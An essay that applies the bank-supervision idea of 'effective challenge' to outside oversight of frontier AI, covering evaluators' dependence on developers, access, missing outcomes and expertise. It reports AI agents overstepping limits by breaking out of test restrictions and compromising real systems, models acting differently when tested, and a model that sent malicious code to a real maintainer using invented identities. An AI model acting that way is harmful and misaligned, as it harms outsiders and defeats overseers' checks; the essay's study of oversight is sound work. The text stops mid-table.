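# What "effective challenge" requires when overseers depend on the builders for expertise

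## What effective challenge means in bank model validation

Effective challenge, a principle of US bank supervision, is critical review of a bank's mathematical models by people who understand the models well enough to find their faults, have reason to report them, and have enough influence to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, set out the principle in April 2011. They and a third agency revised it in April 2026.

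The principle responds to a problem that banks share with other fields. The people who know a complicated system best are usually the people who built it, and they are badly placed to judge it. The problem is acute in advanced AI, because regulators, government institutes and independent testers often rely on an AI company for staff, tools, access or money to examine its systems. Some of that reliance may be harmless and some may ruin the review. Telling them apart requires a clear idea of what the bank supervisors asked for and how much reliance on the builder they would accept.

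### Models, model risk and validation

A bank model turns data into a number the bank will act on, such as the likelihood that an applicant will repay, the value of a derivative, or the amount of capital to hold against losses. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theory and assumptions to input data to produce quantitative estimates. The inputs can include expert opinion as long as the output is a number. Every model has an input component, a processing component that does the calculation, and a reporting component that puts the result into a form managers can use.

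Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rest on wrong or misused model outputs. The agencies give two main causes. A model may contain errors in its theory, data or code, or in the shortcuts its makers took. Or a bank may use a sound model for something its makers never intended, such as applying a model of one group of borrowers to a new product. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because markets and customers change while the model stays the same. In *Op Risk Squared*, a speech for the OCC, Levonian (2012) likened model risk to an operational failure, a breakdown of systems and processes. That comparison fits the supervisors' remedy, which concerns how people check each other's work as much as it concerns mathematics.

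Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and suits its purpose. The agencies divide it into three elements, the first of which evaluates conceptual soundness. Validators read the developer's documentation and test results, ask whether the theory, data and assumptions fit the intended use, compare the design with alternatives, and run further tests of their own. In a sensitivity analysis, for example, they change the inputs slightly, and a large jump in the output suggests that the model is unstable. They also test extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

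Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Validators check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare the model's outputs with those of other models (benchmarking) and study overrides, cases where staff ignore the model's output or change it. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve on it, the model probably needs rebuilding.

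The last element, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, and value-at-risk models are the usual example. Suppose such a model forecasts each evening the trading loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, the validators should see two or three larger losses. If they see ten, the model almost certainly understates the risk, because with a correct model and independent days, ten or more would occur in well under one year in a thousand. The agencies also want validators to check whether the bad days cluster, which a yearly total would hide. For models with long forecast horizons, the outcomes take years to arrive, so the agencies recommend early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a replacement for back-testing.

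Outcomes analysis is the part of validation that depends least on the developer. A validator who only partly understands the theory can still count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. Judging conceptual soundness depends more on the developer, because the validator starts from documents the developer wrote and needs enough skill to see what is missing from them.

### The OCC's bulletin of 2000

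Many of these practices are older than the phrase "effective challenge". The OCC's *Risk Modeling*, a bulletin to national banks dated 30 May 2000, called for banks to have a model's logic independently reviewed, compare the model with others, and check its predictions against later events. The agency had seen several banks seriously harmed because decision makers relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, and it wrote that many more had escaped large losses only by luck.

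The OCC said validators should be "as independent as possible" from the people who construct the model, but it allowed for differences between banks. A large bank with several modelling teams could often find independent reviewers in house. A small bank might have nobody to spare, so the OCC accepted less independence there. Modellers at such a bank had to explain their assumptions and limitations clearly to decision makers, and senior managers had to formally approve any model that set prices or enforced risk limits.

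The bulletin also describes what can go wrong without an independent check. Modellers change their models all the time, often for good reasons. But a modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can sharply reduce a model's estimate of the bank's exposure, or raise the estimated value of a position. Senior managers will rarely notice, and the change can hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit. The OCC therefore wanted banks to document every change and submit it for independent review.

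In 2000, the OCC described a strong test for the code of simple models. Somebody else builds an identical model independently, and if the two agree precisely, they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Because this may cost too much for complex models, the OCC fell back on line-by-line proofreading and comparison with a well-validated benchmark model. It admitted that proofreading can miss errors, and that if the benchmark uses slightly different inputs or theory, the validator has to judge any discrepancy subjectively. Validators therefore already had to rely on weaker checks when a model was too expensive to rebuild, even though the models of the time were far smaller than today's AI systems.

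### Incentives, competence and influence

The April 2011 guidance extended supervisors' attention from validation to the whole life of a model, including its development, use and governance. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Reserve sent it to its regional Reserve Banks with a covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), numbered SR 11-7, and the guidance is usually known by that number.

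The guiding principle of bank model validation is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC define as critical analysis "by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". The last requirement makes the standard demanding, because a reviewer who finds a serious fault and documents it well but changes nothing has not met it. The agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence", and they stated what produces each.

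Validators have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they are more separate from its development, and when pay and corporate culture support challenge. They should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Their pay and performance evaluations can depend directly on the quality of their validations and on how critical and unbiased their reviews are. A supportive culture encourages people to question decisions.

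Model users have an interest in accuracy, and the agencies welcome their challenges, but they also want banks to seek criticism from outside the business line. A trader or loan officer who works with a model every day knows it well and may complain loudly when it gives a bad answer. But users tend to test only the parts that affect their own results. The agencies also call their challenges "asymmetric", because users are less likely to object to an error in their favour.

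Competent validators need technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the line of business in which the bank uses the model, since a mathematically correct formula can still be wrong for the product. The guidance covers competence in less detail than the other two conditions, probably because a bank can usually hire people who have it. Credit scoring and derivative pricing are based on published literature, and many people outside any given modelling team can follow the work.

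Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation, and commitment and support from senior management. Validators should have the authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and the person or unit they report to should have enough standing to ensure that problems are dealt with promptly. The agencies said that if validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

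Internal audit, the department that checks a bank's own controls, reviews the validators in turn. It assesses whether effective challenge is taking place and whether the validators have the right incentives to find and report deficiencies. Auditors who have done validation work themselves should not take part in that assessment.

In this guidance, supervisors set out what they think ought to work, based on "supervisory and industry experience". The guidance contains no data showing that banks with better-paid or more senior validators have fewer model failures. The three conditions are best read as experienced people's diagnosis of how reviews go wrong.

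### How much dependence the 2011 guidance allows

The agencies' guidance does not ask validators to manage without the developer. Validators are usually employees of the bank whose models they check, so complete independence was never the standard. The agencies wrote that "independence is not an end in itself". It matters because it helps align validators' incentives with the goals of validation. Separate reporting lines can support independence, but supervisors should judge it "by actions and outcomes", since a bank may have other ways to secure objectivity and prevent bias.

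That rule is more permissive than it may seem, because a tie between challenger and builder matters only if it changes what the challenger looks for, reports or insists on. It is also harder to apply than checking an organisation chart, because judging outcomes requires someone to know what a good validation would have found.

The agencies even let developers do some of the validation themselves, because they may do it most effectively. An independent party must then review that work critically and carry out additional checks.

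The developer is "an important source of information" about a model, but validators cannot treat the developer as an objective or sole source. They may therefore rely on the developer for explanations, documents and test results if they also have other evidence, such as a benchmark model, their own tests or real outcomes. Documentation should be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its limits are. The agencies noted that developers who know a model well may not see the value of writing this down, and advised banks to give developers incentives to do so.

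A bank that buys a model from a vendor is in the position closest to that of an outside overseer. The vendor has the expertise and may keep the code secret. In 2000 the OCC rejected the argument that the processing in vendor models needs no checking because the models have "met the market test". It reported that banks that validated vendor models properly often found material processing errors. In 2011 the agencies applied the same principles to vendor models as to in-house ones, with some changes of method. The bank should require the vendor to supply evidence about the model's design, test results and a clear statement of its limitations. Where the bank cannot see the code, it should rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which don't require access to it. The bank should also compare the model's forecasts with its own outcomes, which the vendor does not control.

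The agencies were also wary of depending on any one supplier. A bank should keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in house as possible and plan for the vendor withdrawing the model or going out of business. A bank may hire outside experts to do the validation, but somebody inside must be able to understand and evaluate their results.

The agencies offered a more concrete test for influence than for the other conditions. They wrote that it may be demonstrated by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. An outsider can look for such a pattern without relying on anyone's claims about authority or respect. However, excellent developers would leave validators little to change, and a bank that wanted to look well supervised could make many trivial changes. A record of changes is therefore stronger evidence when some of them cost the bank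 money or delayed a launch.

### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes" throughout the life of the model. They need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence within the organisation to bring about change.

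The new text keeps competence and influence almost unchanged, but it replaces incentives with independence and drops the earlier advice on pay and culture. This narrows the idea, since a validator can be independent of the developers and still have no particular reason to examine their work closely. The new text mentions misaligned incentives between development and validation groups only as an example of a conflict of interest that clear roles should address. It also omits the test of whether influence leads to actual changes and the warning against relying on the developer as the sole source.

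The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review" and not on the organisational structure of the bank's risk management. In 2011 they also held that actions and outcomes matter most, but they added detailed advice on reporting lines, authority and additional checks by an independent party. Most of that advice is gone, which gives a bank more freedom to choose an arrangement that suits it but also makes it easier to call a weak arrangement rigorous.

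The revised guidance is also explicitly non-binding and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller banks only if their exposure to model risk is unusually large. The guidance also allows for a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

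A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions of its own, and describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". These are the systems that matter most for AI oversight. The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems from its general risk management practices. The most developed official account of effective challenge therefore does not apply to a large language model, even when a bank uses one.

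The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, announced that the agencies would issue "in the near future" a request for information (a formal call for public comment) covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of artificial intelligence, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order substituted. Independent challenge is one of the framework's sixteen components, and uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It treats some of the older model risk principles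 as instructive but allows the scope, frequency and independence of checks to vary with factors such as a bank's reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

### Terms for AI oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The developer is the company that builds such a system, and a challenger reviews its work. An overseer is a challenger from outside the developer, such as a regulator, a government institute or an independent evaluator. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. An audit is broader and checks a developer's claims and practices against set criteria, using information that is not public. A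 system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, it is developer's evidence, which a challenger should read closely but not rely on alone.

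## What changes when the idea is applied to frontier AI

The bank agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance, but other people have begun to borrow effective challenge for it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, went through the bank practices one by one and judged that effective challenge carries over to AI agents only in part. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity. The argument for carrying the idea over has four premises:

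1. Frontier AI systems can do serious harm through faults their developers have not found, or through uses nobody intended.
2. Developers left to themselves will miss some of those faults or leave them unfixed.
3. Critics with competence, incentives and influence would catch a useful share of what developers miss.
4. Such critics can exist for frontier AI, even though they depend on developers for much of what they need.

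Read strictly, the 2011 definition of a model excludes chatbots, because they output text rather than numbers. This matters little, since the Federal Reserve and OCC added in a footnote that approaches outside the definition should also face rigorous controls. A bigger difference is that AI agents act. A credit model produces an estimate, which somebody usually has time to question before any money moves, whereas an agent may move the money itself. Nagaraj and Lee write the chance that an agent does something harmful during a task as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step and T is the number of steps. If h is one in a thousand and the steps are independent, the agent will do something harmful in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. There is therefore more reason to worry about undiscovered faults in agents than in credit models.

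Events in 2026 support the claim that developers miss problems. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. These episodes don't prove that outsiders would have done better, because in Anthropic's case the models escaped from a test environment that a third party provided.

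The claim with the least evidence is that well-placed critics would catch much of the rest. The bank agencies relied on experience, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. Nagaraj and Lee write that a challenge loses its value if competence, incentives or influence is missing. That is probably too strong, since a competent critic without influence can still publish, and someone else may act on the criticism. But most of the difficulty is whether suitable critics can exist.

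### The challengers and their five dependences

Four kinds of challenger review frontier AI. Internal teams, employed by the developer, are the closest equivalent to bank validators. Anthropic, for example, has a team that stress-tests the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) design and run tests from outside. Commercial auditors sell reviews. Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

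Government institutes have some skills that developers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. A challenger can therefore know more than a developer in some areas while depending on it for expertise in others.

It helps to separate five things that a challenger may need from the developer:

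| Dependence | What the developer supplies | How it can weaken a review |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who learned the work at the company, or who may want a job there | They may share its blind spots or avoid giving offence |
| Tools | Test software, computing power, or AI models that help run the tests | A fault in the tool can hide a fault in the system |
| Access | Permission to use, modify or look inside the system | The company can narrow it or take it away |
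| Information | Training records, incident reports, results of earlier tests | Reviewers can't ask for records they have never heard of |
| Money | Fees, grants or free computing credits | Reviewers who want more work have a reason to be gentle |

A challenger may have some of these and lack others. An evaluator with its own staff and funding may still see only what the company shows it, and a government institute may have access to the system but no record of how the company trained it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for outside scrutiny, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that external experts should examine frontier models. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows how few people outside the companies knew the subject well.

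METR's early work is an example of a review in which the reviewer had no rights. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Many people took this for an audit, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) says that METR audited neither model and did not provide "meaningful oversight". It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version, which had improvements relevant to the dangers they were testing for. The companies had also given METR computing credits for its research.

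METR's testers may have been as skilled as anyone available, but their access limited what they could achieve, and they had no formal influence. METR called the work an informal pilot or a research collaboration, which seems right. Outside reviews have since become deeper. For instance, Anthropic's work with the two government institutes grew from consultations into ongoing access at several stages of development.

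### Outsiders who need an invitation

A bank validator is an employee with a right to see the model. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected a model's owner to provide everything validation required, and expected the bank's control staff to have authority to restrict the model's use. Federal examiners could ask whether the bank met these expectations, although the 2026 revision of the guidance weakened that regulatory backing. An AI company's internal team could have the same rights if management granted them. Most outside evaluators depend on the company's agreement for access.

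Banks face a similar problem when they check a vendor's model without seeing its code. But a bank can refuse to buy the model, which gives the vendor a reason to cooperate. An evaluator of frontier AI can only withhold a favorable assessment.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found little consensus on how outside assessments should be conducted, what they should cover, or how to disclose the results and act on them. There are many proposals for strengthening outside oversight. Anderljung and colleagues suggested giving regulators powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits, and possibly to license the most dangerous models, as financial regulators license banks. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raised the possibility of stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

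*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting outside evaluators now, which would require no new law. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models are aligned. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, with narrow redactions for sensitive material. The developer would publish its planned response. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. This would let evaluators see much of what a bank validator sees, but would not give them the power to stop anything.

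Oversight can reasonably start by agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an arrangement among banks and later became binding by statute. They examined fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that almost all started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This finding warrants some caution because voluntary schemes that faded away are less likely to be on their list.

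Effective challenge is therefore harder for outside reviewers, but still possible. A contract or a statute could give them the rights they lack, and nothing about the technology prevents this. Until then, the review can continue only as long as the company is willing to cooperate.

### Harm that falls on other people

The Federal Reserve and OCC said a bank should examine its models objectively because model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". A trader may profit from a model that makes trades look better than they are, but the bank will eventually bear the losses, so its senior managers have a selfish reason to support the validators.

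This reason is much weaker for frontier AI. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the developer. The difference from banking is one of degree, since failing banks also hurt depositors and taxpayers, and AI companies can lose customers and lawsuits. But the damage from a large catastrophe could be many times what a developer is able to pay.

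The choice of risk standard can hide danger to people outside the company. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A reviewer who considers only the company's objectives could honestly report a low risk to the company from a system that is dangerous to everyone else.

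If a bank's validators miss something, the bank also has capital to absorb the loss. The 2011 guidance allowed banks to hold extra capital against model risk. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. In the usual mathematics of financial risk, adding an amount m of capital to a position X lowers its measured risk by the same amount, ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m. This works because the loss and the capital are both money. Nobody has a common unit for a leaked medical record and a broken power station. The safeguards around an agent are not interchangeable either, because a company cannot use spare reviewing capacity to undo an action. Some harm, such as an agent sending stolen data to a stranger, can't be undone by any reserve.

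Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. They prove this in a model where reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, so the proof does not rule out a human check beforehand. Timing therefore matters for a challenger, because a finding that arrives after the harm may help next time, but no capital cushion can absorb the harm already done.

Because of this difference, the agencies' original reason for trusting a company to organise its own challenge doesn't apply here. The idea of challenge still applies, but somebody who answers to the potential victims needs enough power to make the developer act when a fix is expensive and the danger falls on others. In practice that probably means a government, a court, or a contract that the company can't easily escape.

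### Few outcomes to check against

Back-testing needs little help from the developer, but it does need outcomes. For catastrophic AI risks there are, fortunately, almost none.

If a system runs for n independent years without a catastrophe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the annual chance of one is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Those years could be spread over any number of copies of the same system running in similar conditions, but developers replace their models long before they accumulate that much operating time.

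Banks have a milder form of the same problem. International capital rules for loans are meant to ensure that a bank can cover its losses in all but one year out of a thousand, but no bank has a thousand years of records. Supervisors therefore use stress tests to check whether a bank would survive a severe recession or market crash. In a reverse stress test, analysts start with the bank's failure and work backwards to what could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee consider the reverse form especially useful for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous situations in advance.

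Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, took up the missing outcomes with 22 experts at a workshop. A risk model in their sense is an estimate of how an AI system could lead to harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The group found no full replacement for checking such estimates against events, but it discussed several partial ones:

- Analysts can vary uncertain inputs and see whether the conclusion survives. If it barely moves when one input changes a lot, an error in that input matters less.
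- Experiments can check single steps. In an "uplift" study, researchers measure how much better novices do at a task such as hacking when they have an AI model to help them. They can compare the result with what the risk model assumed.
- Several teams can build separate risk models. Two models may disagree about the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which is often what a decision maker needs to know.

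None of these is as good as an observed outcome. A conclusion can be stable and wrong, and separate risk models may agree because their makers consulted the same experts. Some teams now use language models to simulate experts because human ones are scarce. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the simulated experts are the same kind of system as the one being assessed. They also note that most risk models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their estimates may be closer to a minimum. Such estimates are good enough for comparing safeguards but are poor support for a claim that a system is safe.

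Data on outcomes do exist for less extreme failures, but they are hard to obtain. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers disclose little about how people use their systems, and that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that attract publicity. The challenger therefore depends on the developer for information that a bank validator would routinely have.

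Back-testing does not work for catastrophic risks because there are no outcomes to check predictions against. A challenger can still show that a developer's safety argument is bad by finding a false assumption or a dangerous behaviour, but showing that the argument is good is much harder. The 2011 guidance sensibly advises banks that have too little data for proper validation to tell the people who rely on the model and add other controls. An AI developer could do the same, but this advice does not help it decide whether those controls are enough.

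### No rival model to build

Bank validators can benchmark a fast pricing model against a slower, more accurate version, or a credit model against a vendor's. They can also have someone rebuild a simple model from scratch.

Almost nobody can rebuild a frontier model. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is for years ahead, and it isn't the price of one model, but no non-profit can spend nearly that much. Ziosi and colleagues say that even the skills and equipment for rigorous testing are concentrated in a handful of organisations.

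Comparing one company's system with another's helps a challenger spot odd behaviour, but it is less useful for deciding whether that behaviour is acceptable. Unlike two pricing models that estimate the same price, two chatbots may give different but equally good answers to the same question. Companies that use similar data and methods may also produce systems with similar faults. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank "a false degree of comfort", and this risk is greater with frontier AI.

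However, a challenger can rebuild the case for an AI system's safety without rebuilding the system. At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, some participants wanted developers to produce a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators would then test, dispute or extend using their own information. This needs good people and good information, but far less computing power than rebuilding the system. The paper adds the condition that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

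The lack of a rival model makes effective challenge harder, though perhaps by less than one would expect. When a vendor keeps its code secret, a bank may have to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis. Benchmarking is less informative for an AI system, but a challenger with enough access can still do sensitivity analysis by varying the inputs and seeing how the outputs change.

### A system that is general and keeps changing

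A mortgage-default model predicts one thing, so validators can check that its data represent the bank's borrowers, try extreme inputs, and write down the limits of its use. A frontier model can be used for many different tasks. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, and that what a frontier model can do depends on the instructions it receives and the tools people connect to it. Evaluators may underestimate a model because they give it fewer attempts, less computing time or worse tools than its eventual users will. They can only test a sample of the possible uses, and they need experts in many fields to choose that sample well.

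Bank models are also fairly stable. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year and for validation of material changes before they took effect. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that this approach assumes, mostly implicitly, that a validated model will keep producing stable results between reviews. An AI developer may change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Attackers also change their methods and look for whatever the last review missed. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally wanted important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to trigger an update without waiting for a fixed date. That would require a standing group of reviewers, whereas a bank can often manage with periodic reviews.

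The check also has to come earlier, because a challenger who arrives a week before launch may be too late. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, since an unused model can do little damage. But OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and testing, before public release was at issue. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a model could have significant effects before wide deployment, for example if somebody stole it or the company used it internally.

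All this makes effective challenge harder, possibly much harder, but more reviewers, earlier access and repeated tests would help. A more troubling possibility is that a system may recognise a test and behave differently. Nagaraj and Lee say this has no counterpart in banking, and they are right about the models that the 2011 guidance covered, which give the same answer whether or not a validator is testing them. A reviewer of frontier AI could have the competence, incentives and influence that the agencies asked for and still approve a dangerous system because the evidence was misleading. How far the analogy with banking holds depends on whether reviewers can get evidence that the system is less able to influence, such as records of its behaviour in real use or measurements of its internal workings. Developers currently control most of both kinds of evidence.

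## Competence to judge a system one could not have built

More informative evidence helps only if the reviewer can interpret it. A bank can usually hire validators who could have built the model themselves. Few people outside the leading AI companies have trained a frontier system, so most outside challengers must judge systems they could not have built. Air accident investigators assess aircraft they could not have designed, so outside challenge can still work, but its success depends largely on which skills the challenger lacks.

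One hard case is a developer's claim that a new training method has removed a dangerous tendency, such as attacking outsiders' computers to help finish a task.

### Building, testing, interpreting and noticing gaps

An evaluator needs to know how to test a model but can mostly do without the skill to build one, which involves devising the method and making it work at very large scale. To test a model, the evaluator has to create situations in which a tendency to misbehave would appear, give the model enough tools and time to act on it, and make sure the experiment harms nobody.

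Interpreting the results is harder. Suppose the old model attacked outsiders in 60 of 100 test runs and the retrained model in none. The method may have worked, or the new model may recognise tests and behave well in them. By Bayes' theorem, an evaluator who sees this result should multiply the earlier odds of recognition against real improvement by this ratio:

P(no attacks | the model recognises the test) / P(no attacks | the tendency is gone)

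Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds barely change, and another thousand runs of the same kind would not change them either. The evaluator needs an observation that the two explanations predict differently, such as how the model behaves in real use.

Of the skills a reviewer needs, noticing what is missing from a file is the closest to building. A developer's report might describe the final model but leave out three earlier versions on which the method failed. It might also lack a comparison model trained the same way but without the new method. People learn to expect this information by seeing how the work is usually done. A checklist can partly replace that experience, but it covers only omissions that someone has already encountered.

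A broad request for records can also make up for some missing inside knowledge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling files for METR in August when it came across a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. This was how it found its fourth case of a model breaking into a real system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR did not have to know where the gap was, because it had asked for enough material that the company looked again.

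### Fluency without practice

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as fluently as practitioners without ever having done it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same non-mathematical questions about the field. Nine specialists tried to tell which was which. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

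A fluent evaluator could follow the developer's account of the training method, ask why there was no comparison model, and recognise an evasive answer. Fluency therefore covers much of the interpretation, but it would not be enough to run the tests, and the evaluator might not know how often such methods fail in ways nobody writes down.

Most practitioners in this field work for a few developers, so outsiders acquire fluency partly with those companies' cooperation and may pick up the companies' assumptions along with the vocabulary. Their fluency probably also becomes outdated faster than it would in physics.

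Overseers could also draw on experience from other fields, which Collins and Evans call "referred expertise". Someone who has reviewed safety arguments for nuclear plants may well notice that a developer tested a training method only under favourable conditions, even though they won't know whether the method is sound.

### How a novice can choose between experts

A minister or a judge will usually not be fluent either, and has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: how well each expert argues and answers the other side, whether other experts agree, what assessments qualified people have made of each expert (including through credentials), what interests each expert has, and how often each has been right before.

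Goldman thought the track record might be the best of these. Someone who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. The claim about the dangerous tendency may be impossible to check this way, since the tendency might appear only in rare and serious circumstances. But a regulator could ask the developer and its critics to write down smaller predictions before release, such as how often monitoring will catch the model exceeding its instructions in ordinary use, and compare them with the count three months later.

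The other kinds of evidence are weaker here. A confident speaker can win an argument with a bad case. Experts may have a stake in the answer, such as shares in the company. Goldman pointed out that agreement adds little unless the experts are at least partly independent, so agreement among ten people who learned the subject at one company may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

These methods can help a novice choose between competent people, but they can't make anyone competent, so at least some of the overseer's people have to be able to test the system and interpret the results.

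### What AISI and Anthropic each established

The UK's AISI faced the problem of the dangerous tendency after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

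AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of a security alert. The alert came from general monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the exercise itself. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which was common practice. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the task appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution. A group that can measure dangerous abilities may still be poor at containing them. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the developers have no better record.

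AISI and Anthropic both published investigations on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report AISI's in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary Mythos 5 had been working from just before the attack and added as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

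With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, although for some models this depended on the question's wording.

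The team also listed fifteen bad arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as fictional. All fifteen arguments favoured carrying on, so the researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model. The researchers concede that much of their evidence is the models' own answers and written reasoning, which they cannot verify.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events from the developer's side. By Anthropic's count, the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic examined all nine transcripts and did not play down what it found. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

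The institute had one clear advantage, which was that it could compare rival companies' products. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them, reading each model's full reasoning. They recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
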